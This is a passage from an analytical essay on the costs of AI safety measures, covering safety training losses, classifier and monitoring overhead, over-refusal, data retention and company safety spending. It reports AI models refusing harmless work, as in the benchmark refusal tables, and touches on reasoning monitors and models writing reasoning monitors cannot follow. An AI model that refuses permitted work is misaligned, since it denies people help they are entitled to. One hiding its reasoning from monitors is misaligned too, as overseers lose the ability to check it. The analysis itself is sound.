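But most of the gain came from teaching the model to follow instructions. OpenAI had put helpfulness first in the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues show that InstructGPT would follow some instructions that could do harm. InstructGPT wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that instruction the difference disappeared, and when asked for offensive text, InstructGPT wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

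Teaching a model to decline harmful requests is closer to the safety work that Dafoe expects developers to neglect when they compete. Huang and colleagues measured how much performance models lose from this kind of training, so InstructGPT's popularity doesn't contradict their results.

### What carries over to frontier developers

Frontier developers rarely publish a model's scores from before its safety training, and outsiders can usually test only the finished product. OpenAI published such scores for InstructGPT in 2022, but most of the newer evidence comes from open models. The largest performance losses measured on those models are probably greater than a frontier developer would accept.

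Huang and colleagues took finished reasoning models and trained them further on safety data alone. They acknowledge that this simplifies what companies do, and quote DeepSeek's description of a final stage that improves helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. A developer that controls the whole process can mix in other data, stop when scores begin to fall, and try again if the result is poor. It would have little incentive to release a model that had lost half its reasoning accuracy.

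The size of the loss is uncertain even for a single open model. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal. The model's MATH500 score fell from 91.6% to 48.8% in Huang and colleagues' tests, but from 92.6% to 74.4% in Xie and colleagues' tests. The two teams' GPQA results were almost identical. Because their MATH500 scores after training differed by more than 25 points, neither score is a good guide to what a frontier developer would find with another model and its own data.

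The evidence is mixed on whether larger models lose less performance. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with the original wording of DirectRefusal, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 71 points on MATH500, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost only 18. On GPQA, however, the larger model lost 25 points and the smaller one 14. Size didn't help GPT-3 either. Without pretraining text mixed into the training, its largest version lost 18 points on SQuADv2 and its smallest lost 11. Askell and colleagues found that large models did better than small ones, but they tested a prompt, which changes a model far less than safety training does.

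Sun and colleagues came closest to frontier scale when they applied SAVeR² to DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. The model's score rose from 38% to 73% on a test of whether it reasons safely about risky requests, but fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. DeepSeek had already given the model some safety training, so these changes show the effect of adding more. The comparison leaves out programming, where their 7-billion-parameter model lost the most. DeepSeek-R1 also dates from January 2025, and frontier models are now much more capable.

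Frontier developers may also need more safety training than these experiments included, because their models carry out long tasks on computers and attackers keep looking for new ways around refusals. Tests with short questions and clear answers may not show whether a model has become less persistent or takes less initiative on long tasks, which customers could care about more than a one-point drop on MMLU.

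The best results with open models suggest that careful training can limit the loss on standard tests to a point or two, which customers might not notice. But they would notice a model that refused a fifth of their harmless requests, as the improved version of SAVeR² did in tests designed to provoke refusals. For a developer that can afford careful training, over-refusal may therefore be a stronger reason to hold back on safety training than lost reasoning ability.

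## What safeguards cost in deployed products

A developer pays for safety training once per model, but it pays for a filter every time a customer uses the product. A filter may check the customer's request, the model's answer or both. Each check takes computing power and can delay the response, and the filter will block some harmless requests because they look dangerous.

### Computing power and waiting time

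The computing power a language model needs per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. A filter with a tenth as many parameters as the main model therefore adds about 10% to the computing power needed if it reads every input and output. Some sources instead give the overhead as a share of the total, which produces a smaller number. For example, a filter that adds 25% to the cost of running a model accounts for 20% of the combined bill. Amodei's figure of close to 5% is a share of the total, equivalent to an overhead of about 5.3%.

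How long the customer waits depends on when the filter runs. If it checks the request before the model starts, it delays the first word of every answer. It can also check while the model is writing, but then the developer wastes computation whenever the filter blocks the request. Answers can likewise be checked before or while they are shown. Checking a complete answer first makes the customer wait for the whole text. If the filter checks the answer as it appears, the customer may read part of a dangerous answer before the filter cuts it off.

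### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

A filter typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold the developer chooses. A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, because some harmless requests score as high as harmful ones. For example, a nurse's question about how an infection spreads can look much like a question from someone who wants to spread one.

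Harmful requests are also rare, so even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks about 50 harmless ones and at most one harmful one. In general, the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one is

$$\frac{f(1-b)}{d\,b}$$

where $b$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $d$ is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, the same filter blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one, although it has become no less accurate.

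The next table uses invented numbers to show what a developer might face when choosing a threshold for a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 500 |
| Medium | 95 | 5,000 |
| Strict | 99 | 20,000 |

Moving the threshold from lenient to medium blocks 300 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one, and moving it from medium to strict blocks 3,750 more. The last few harmful requests are hard to catch without blocking many harmless ones because they look most like ordinary requests. A developer loses customers over false alarms but bears only part of the harm from the requests it misses, so it has a reason to choose a more lenient threshold than would be best for society.

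### How Anthropic's filters became cheaper

Anthropic has published both costs for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block. The list might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing the method, reports that the prototype refused many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that version's inference overhead at 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, acknowledges that the added refusals and computing "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. This is direct evidence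 from a developer that such drawbacks can hinder the deployment of a safeguard that works.

The successor checks conversations in two stages. First, a small classifier called a probe examines the main model's calculations as it writes. Since the model does these calculations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe flags something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together and makes the final decision with the probe.

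If the probe costs $c_1$ per exchange, the larger classifier costs $c_2$, and the probe passes on a share $e$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Anthropic also tested a classifier that read both sides of every exchange. It protected the model better than the 2025 filters but needed 50% more computing power, which would bring the overhead to about 36%. If a probe that uses almost no computing power sent the classifier only 2% of exchanges, the overhead would fall to about 0.7%. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying customers, because it doesn't block anything by itself. If it flags 2% of harmless exchanges and the classifier blocks one in 40 of those, only 0.05% of harmless exchanges are refused.

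These shares are illustrative, but the results are close to Anthropic's. Anthropic reports that the new system adds roughly 1% overhead and has a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests, down 87% from the earlier version. It also found the new system harder to get around, so the savings did not come from weaker protection.

The version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, describes a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with the classifier that read every exchange in full. The reduction is about 27-fold compared with the 2025 filters.

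The savings could pay for the research. A company that spends $1 billion a year running a model would pay $237 million for the 2025 filters and about $10 million for the new ones. Even if the new system cost $50 million to develop, the company would recover the money in less than three months. The new filters are an example of Christiano's second response to the alignment tax, making safety cheaper, and they removed most of a recurring cost within about a year.

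All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements without access to its traffic. Anthropic measured the new system's refusals during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, but the 1% is the cost the system would add to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Amodei's figure of close to 5%, published in the same month as the new paper, may describe models with older or additional classifiers. It is probably the better guide to what Anthropic was paying at the time, while the 1% shows what the new design could achieve.

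Anthropic's post gives no figure for waiting time. An average would be a poor guide, because a two-stage system delays some customers more than others. If the first check adds 0.01 seconds to every exchange and the second check adds 1 second to 2% of them, the average delay is 0.03 seconds. But a customer whose work often looks suspicious would regularly wait a second longer than everyone else.

### Who gets the false alarms

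Refusals are also unevenly spread. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested the earlier filters on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

At the average rate of 0.38%, someone who asks 20 questions a week would get an extra refusal about once every three months. A research chemist who asks 20 questions a week like those in GPQA would get about five extra refusals a week. The chemist may well cancel a subscription that most customers are happy with, and a company that looks only at its average refusal rate won't see why.

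Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while giving the same protection, so a developer can reduce over-refusal by using more computing power. If a company reports only its computing use or only its over-refusal rate, the figure is misleading, since a filter can run on little computing power because it refuses too many legitimate requests from chemists.

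Models also refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) tests whether AI models can screen biological sequences for hazards, which is itself a safety task. The table shows how often three Claude models declined to make a judgement.

| Model | Declined to judge a toxin | Declined to judge a harmless sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
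| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 turned away more than a third of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 turned away far fewer, and it turned away toxins at a rate close enough to Sonnet's that the difference could be chance. So a model can refuse much less harmless work without clearly becoming less cautious about dangerous work. However, a low refusal rate isn't enough, since Haiku 4.5 never declined the task but approved every toxin it was given.

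Sonnet 5's refusal rate of 37.6% is consistent with the 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its filters, because Anthropic's figure covers ordinary traffic, where few customers ask about biological sequences. If one request in 1,000 were like those in *BioFirewall*, refusing 37.6% of them would raise the overall refusal rate by about 0.04 percentage points. A laboratory that wanted to use the model for screening would still find it close to useless.

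Content moderators can have the same problem with other developers' models. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which models decide whether posts break a platform's rules, excluded some models from its main analysis because they so often failed to respond. GPT-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed on over 90% of cases, so a platform couldn't use it to find abusive posts. *GMP* attributes the failures to the model's safety training, although most of them were empty responses, which can also have technical causes.

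### Identity checks and weaker models

A developer can reduce false alarms by applying a more lenient threshold to customers whose occupation it has confirmed, such as chemists. If a half-hour identity check spares a chemist five refusals a week that each waste six minutes, the chemist recovers the time within the first week. A student with one question has less to gain, and may go to a competitor rather than send a copy of a passport.

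Identity checks also give little protection when an attacker steals an approved customer's login details. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempts to misuse AI models have involved stolen business credentials.

A developer can also pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A legitimate user, such as a nurse, still gets an answer, though perhaps a less useful one, and a person with bad intentions gets less help. If a refusal costs a customer $1 in lost value and a weaker answer costs 20 cents, the developer can accept five times as many false alarms for the same total loss, and so could set a stricter threshold. But this works only if the weaker model is safe to use for the request, and customers who have paid for the best model may resent getting answers from a weaker one.

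### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers may want to monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because the reasoning can reveal a plan that the answer doesn't. This takes more computing power than checking only the answer because there is more to read. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the monitor is a model a tenth of its size. Checking only the answer adds about 1% to the computing power used, while checking the reasoning as well adds 10%.

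Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also take more computing power. Training might teach the model to solve problems in fewer words by using abbreviations that no monitor can follow. If, for illustration, readable reasoning takes 6,000 tokens and abbreviated reasoning takes 4,000, a developer that insists on readable reasoning uses 50% more tokens for that part of the work, not counting those the monitor uses to read it. In Leike's terms, this is a performance tax converted into computing power. Its size depends on how much shorter the unreadable reasoning would be.

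A monitor that reads conversations afterwards doesn't delay customers. It can also read only a sample, or look for patterns across many conversations. All of these methods require storing the conversations, which many business customers object to.

### The dispute over data retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often handle information that they don't want a supplier to keep. Some AI customers therefore have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. In June 2026, Anthropic made an exception to these agreements for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that, from 9 June, the company would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days for safety purposes, on every platform that offered the models. The change didn't affect consumer subscribers, because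 Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse, such as the use of a stolen account, is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. If a thief uses a bank's account, each request may look normal, and only a change in the pattern of use reveals the theft.

Under the rule, a hospital with a zero-retention agreement, for example, could either let Anthropic hold its patients' information for 30 days or use a less capable Claude model on the old terms. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses complained they could hardly use the best models for sensitive work.

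Anthropic eventually conceded that its data retention policy would be unpopular and posed a risk to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI didn't follow, and announced its own zero-retention option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

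Less than a month later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until the new system was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic had adopted a safety measure that it considered important, then suspended it for some customers after they objected and a rival offered better terms. This fits the models in which a company finds restraint hard to maintain alone. However, it is unclear how much of the change was due to OpenAI, because the complaints alone might have been enough.

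Anthropic began introducing an early version of the new system in November 2026. Customers must still keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but they store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for these models, told Metz that Anthropic's software would run occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If a scan finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic receives an alert but can't see the data.

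Turow expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" beside what customers already pay for cloud storage. That is again the seller's estimate, and it omits the cost of designing the system with more than 100 customers and three cloud providers. The new arrangement may also protect less when the customer's own staff misuse the model, because the alert and the evidence go to the organisation responsible, and Anthropic has only the alert to act on. It should work well against a thief, because the customer is then the victim and wants to stop the attack.

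OpenAI is testing a more private system, which Metz reports would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. If customers come to expect this level of privacy, safeguards that require a developer's staff to read conversations will become harder to sell.

It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the June rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes that Anthropic discusses Fable's data-retention problem in its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it filed in October before selling shares to the public. He lists the problem among several reasons for what he considered a disappointing third quarter, in which revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion. The others include a strong new model from OpenAI and customers' dislike of three Opus models, so the effect of retention can't be isolated from the revenue total.

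If the rule had reduced that quarter's revenue by 1%, Anthropic would have lost about $170 million. But some customers who rejected Fable probably paid for Opus instead, so Anthropic would have lost less than the drop in Fable's sales.

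## What companies report spending and what they say holds them back

In the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't limit themselves in the same way, according to an article by the news agency AFP on TechCentral.ie. The same worry appears in the models of races, and here a company taking part in a race states it.

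In a September draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns on it were unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The company also said it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research.

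Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures that thezvi quotes from the public version. But it has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which AFP notes it must pay regardless of its sales. The salaries of another hundred safety researchers would be small next to these sums. The chips and experienced engineers they need are harder to get than money because other teams want them too, so the limits that Anthropic describes are probably mostly opportunity costs.

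Delay costs also appear in the prospectus, where Anthropic says that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. AFP reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. That figure shows how quickly customers move to new models, but not how much a delay would cost. If a customer who spent $100 a month on an old model spends $110 on its successor, all $110 counts as revenue from new models. Without the release, Anthropic might still have earned $100 from that customer, or nothing if a rival had released something better.

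Two customers supplied almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long contract to keep them from leaving, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report on the company's draft prospectus. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* puts the two customers' current share at about a fifth. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September was about $35 billion, so if the two are of similar size, losing one over a safeguard would cost roughly $3.5 billion a year, however little the safeguard cost to run.

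Anthropic also warns about the cost of too little safety. It may discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as The New Republic quotes. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. These expenses and uninsured losses raise $L$, the part of the harm that the company bears, and give it a reason to take care that doesn't depend on goodwill.

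### How far to trust a risk disclosure

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the important risks. Investors can sue if its registration statement misstates something important or omits something they needed to know, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Adding a warning takes little effort and can help protect the company from such a lawsuit. If Anthropic's growth slows because it held back a model, its lawyers can point to the sentence about capability gains. The State of AI, an industry website, says such passages are meant to warn investors that they might lose money.

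Lawyers therefore include risks that are merely possible. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Even so, Anthropic's list is long. Wang and Soni counted about 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of the draft, compared with 38 of 277 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

The statement that safety measures "could" slow progress doesn't show that they have. Anthropic's lawyers would have had reason to include it whether the company expected to slow by 1% or 30%. A company may also write "could" about something that has already happened, although American courts have let investors sue companies for presenting such events as mere possibilities. The reported revenue from new models is better evidence, because it describes the past and Anthropic could be liable for getting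 it wrong.

Anthropic also had reasons to understate or overstate the cost of safety. Thezvi argues that the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it would look as normal as possible to investors. He reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Within weeks of selling its shares, the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, which suggests he was right that it had played these things down. But alarming language can also make a product sound powerful. Dagens PS reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the public warnings by Anthropic researchers in September might partly be "PR and marketing".

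### Computing power promised and delivered

How companies use their chips and staff is stronger evidence than a warning in a prospectus. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. Because this amount was fixed, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI's computing power grew. If OpenAI used ten times as much over the four years as it had secured at the start, the team would receive 2% of the total.

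The team apparently didn't get even the fixed amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its share never came close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and publicly wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", which supports Fortune's report. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. This is fairly direct evidence that opportunity cost reduced safety work at a frontier developer, because OpenAI had the chips and chose to use them for something else.

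In 2026, OpenAI's new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored, depending on the workload, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. This figure is different from OpenAI's old 20% promise. OpenAI requires monitoring during reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever anyone runs the stronger Astra. Detectors that use little computing power examine the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI agents that investigate further. Anthropic's filters also work in two stages. If the monitored work used half of OpenAI's computing power, the system would add about 10% to the company's total.

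OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that he also called for an industry slowdown on the day OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. When agents can turn chips directly into research, each chip becomes more valuable both to the teams that build stronger models and to safety researchers, but a company that wants to stay ahead may still find it harder to spare chips for safety.

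Changes to teams are hard to interpret from outside. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even an undisputed closure wouldn't show how much safety work a company does, since the company could move the same people and tasks to another department.

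### What Anthropic measured

In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and the share was about 12% for research carried out by AI, The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports. Anthropic published the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to track how developers divide their computing power.

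The 6% figure depends on what counts as safety work. Anthropic calls it conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. In a hypothetical breakdown, 6% of research computing power goes to safety alone, 20% to work that serves both aims equally and 74% to capability alone. Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6%, splitting the shared work evenly would give 16%, and counting all of it as safety would give 26%. Anthropic's rule is closest to Dafoe's narrow use of "safety", which leaves out work that also improves performance.

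Measuring safety spending by computing power also leaves out staff time. Some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. A team could spend a month closely studying ten conversations and use almost no computing power.

The next table shows what each of these percentages refers to, along with a well-known proposal for how much developers should spend.

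| Figure | Share of what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI, 2023) | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Promised, reportedly never delivered |
| About 20% (OpenAI, 2026) | Added to the computing power of monitored work | Company's estimate |
| About 6% (Anthropic, 2026) | Computing power for AI research in one week | Company's measurement |
| About 12% (Anthropic, 2026) | Computing power for research carried out by AI | Company's measurement |
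| At least a third (*Science*, 2024) | AI research budgets | Proposal |

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed that large technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although the 6% covers only computing power and the proposed third covers whole research budgets. The gap would be much smaller under the broadest count in the invented breakdown.

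Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of its computing power, which allows a rough estimate of the delay from doing more safety research. If a developer raised the safety share of its research computing power from 6% to a third, the share left for capability research would fall from 94% to about 67%. Capability research would slow by about 16%, so a year's progress would take a little over 14 months. The delay would be shorter if safety research also improved the models. For a company whose rivals are only a few months behind, losing even two months is a large sacrifice to make alone, but it would matter much less if its rivals did the same.

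Anthropic moved staff as well as chips in 2026. In November it announced that more than 100 people would join the dozens of technical employees it had already transferred to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Thezvi puts the company's headcount at about 5,300, so 100 people are just under 2% of it. The loss to Anthropic's other work is probably larger than that share suggests, because the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models and the second includes senior technical leaders. We would also need to know how many people already worked on safety to tell whether Anthropic doubled its effort or increased it slightly.

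The company could also afford the transfers more easily than most. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A smaller developer that needed its next model to attract investors might not have been able to make similar transfers.

Outsiders can't yet check any of these numbers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, with details such as the hours used, the type of work and the model. Auditors could then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. In the paper's examples, capability research takes 66% of computing power at a company under no limits and 20% at a company that has agreed to slow down.

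Such a log could detect a change from 66% to 20%, but it would be a poor way to check small safety budgets. Dean and Larsen think that companies determined to mislead could defeat simple records, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error could be as large as Anthropic's entire reported spending on safety research.

### What organisations that use AI report

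There are too few frontier developers for an ordinary survey, so researchers have surveyed the much larger group of organisations that use AI. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual review of data on the field, lists the main obstacles businesses say they face with responsible-AI measures, such as checks for privacy, security and bias. Gaps in knowledge came first, at 59%, followed by budget constraints at 48% and regulatory uncertainty at 41%. Respondents could name more than one obstacle.

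The previous year's edition used a survey of about 750 business leaders by the consulting firm McKinsey. Knowledge and training gaps again came first, at 51%, followed by resource or budget constraints at 45% and regulatory uncertainty at 40%. Cost therefore ranked second in both editions. The true difference between the top two may be smaller, because a company can close many knowledge gaps by paying for training or hiring specialists.

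More businesses named each obstacle in the later survey, yet the share with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Managers may report an obstacle that hasn't stopped their company. Some businesses may learn how expensive a measure is only when they start to introduce it, and then pay for it anyway.

The surveys also cover different costs from those a frontier developer weighs. A bank that uses a chatbot may lack money for an audit, but it doesn't have to decide whether to give 10,000 chips to alignment research or whether to postpone a model that its rivals are about to match. "Budget constraints" would not describe either decision well at a company with $132 billion in the bank. And since managers report their own reasons, they may blame the budget rather than admit that they consider the risk unimportant.

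### Whether buyers pay for safety

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it believes building safe AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it". In the earlier formula, the second belief means that $G$, the extra profit from customers who want a safety measure, is large. If that is right, companies would adopt many safety measures without outside pressure.

Some figures seem to support Anthropic. Vercel, a platform that lets software developers send requests to many AI models, publishes data on what its customers choose. AFP reports that open models processed more than half of the text on the platform in August 2026, but that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Since Anthropic handled less than half of the text, customers must have paid, on average, at least about twice as much per unit of text for its models as for the others.

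Safety may not be why Vercel's customers paid for Claude. According to the research institute Epoch AI, open models are about four months behind closed ones on average, so a developer with a difficult programming task has a good reason to pay for Claude even without considering safety. To isolate the value of safety, researchers would need to compare products that differ in little else, or offer buyers the same model with and without a safeguard at different prices. Other kinds of buyers might also value safety differently from Vercel's customers, who are software developers. A hospital or a bank, for example, might pay more for protection against rare failures.

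Open models' share of the text on Vercel has grown from 13% in April, which suggests that many buyers are willing to do without a closed developer's safeguards when a cheaper model is good enough. That may be reasonable for a company that uses AI to sort delivery addresses, which has little use for a bioweapons filter. But the filter protects other people, and the company doesn't consider them when it chooses a model.

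Falling prices may make some safety measures harder to afford. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in 2026, AFP reports. If human review of suspicious conversations had cost 5 cents for that amount of text throughout, its share of the price would have risen from 0.3% to 10%. A filter's cost depends mainly on computing power, so it would probably have fallen along with the price. Anthropic warns that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Customers might then give more weight to safety because the models would differ less in other ways, or they might buy the cheapest model.

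The dispute over data retention is more informative because buyers reacted to a particular safety measure, which many of them disliked. Anthropic spent hundreds of hours working with customers on a replacement safeguard and won't charge for it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The company may recover the expense by keeping customers who would otherwise have left, but they would be staying because the new safeguard is less intrusive. No one has shown that they would have paid more for it.

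Investors reward growth more visibly than safety. AFP reports that shareholders were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic in mid-August, and that expectations fell to around $1.5 trillion after quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. If a safety measure cut growth by even a small part of that difference, executives could reasonably fear for the share price. The 93 pages of warnings didn't prevent a record share sale, but investors may have been buying the fast-growing revenue in spite of Anthropic's caution.

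## When companies cut, kept or paid for safety

OpenAI gave testers about six months to examine GPT-4 before it released the model in March 2023. By April 2025, staff and outside groups had only days to test its latest models, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals.

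The Washington Post had described a similar rush in July 2024. According to its sources, OpenAI squeezed the tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date, and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

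OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient and therefore shorter. It agrees with its critics that testing takes less time, but not that the tests have become worse. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, but they mostly find dangers that someone has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. To find them in one week, a team would have needed automation to make it about nine times as fast.

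Testing also costs more as a company grows, even if the tests stay the same, because the revenue lost to delay far exceeds the testers' wages. Suppose a new model would earn $2 million a week more than the one it replaces. Testing it for 26 weeks instead of one would cost $50 million in lost revenue. If the new model would earn an extra $50 million a week, the same 25-week delay would cost $1.25 billion.

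### Promises that depend on rivals

The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A new clause lets it loosen its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

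This reasoning works for some kinds of harm, but not for accidents. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops ten people a year from getting help with a cyberattack. If a rival then offers an equally capable model with no filter, nine of the ten may switch to it, and OpenAI's filter stops only one. The filter may also lose OpenAI more business than before, because customers who dislike refusals can switch too. Precautions against accidents stay just as useful, because even if a rival's agents break into one hospital's computers, OpenAI's agents can still break into another's.

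The clause also gives the least careful developer more influence. OpenAI could lower its safeguards most of the way to that developer's level, and a third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's lower safeguards to justify lowering its own. But the clause only permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

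Less than a year earlier, Amodei had presented the policy as evidence that Anthropic took safety seriously. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said the company's commitments had "held up pretty well" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

A promise to pause does a company no harm until its safeguards fall behind its models, and then keeping the promise may lose it its position in the market. Under the new condition, Anthropic is most likely to pause when it has a comfortable lead, which is also when pausing would harm it least. The promise no longer applies in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because a senior officer gave competition as a reason. The old promise was never tested, so we can't tell whether Anthropic would have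 kept it.

### Keeping a model from the public

Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months in 2022 and 2023. Amodei said at CFR that the company wasn't sure how safe the new technology was and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei said the delay "had real commercial consequences", since Anthropic might otherwise have had ChatGPT's success.

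Nobody can measure what Anthropic lost by delaying Claude, because nobody knows how popular an earlier release would have been. Claude was the company's first product, so Anthropic gave up a chance at early fame rather than existing sales. Amodei also had a reason to stress the sacrifice, because he told the story when asked whether Anthropic's mission was "all marketing".

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organisations could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it probably lost less than the value of those sales. It was short of computing power, so it could use the freed chips to serve customers of other Claude models. If an hour on a chip would have earned $10 with Mythos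 Preview and earned $8 with an older model, the restriction cost $2 an hour.

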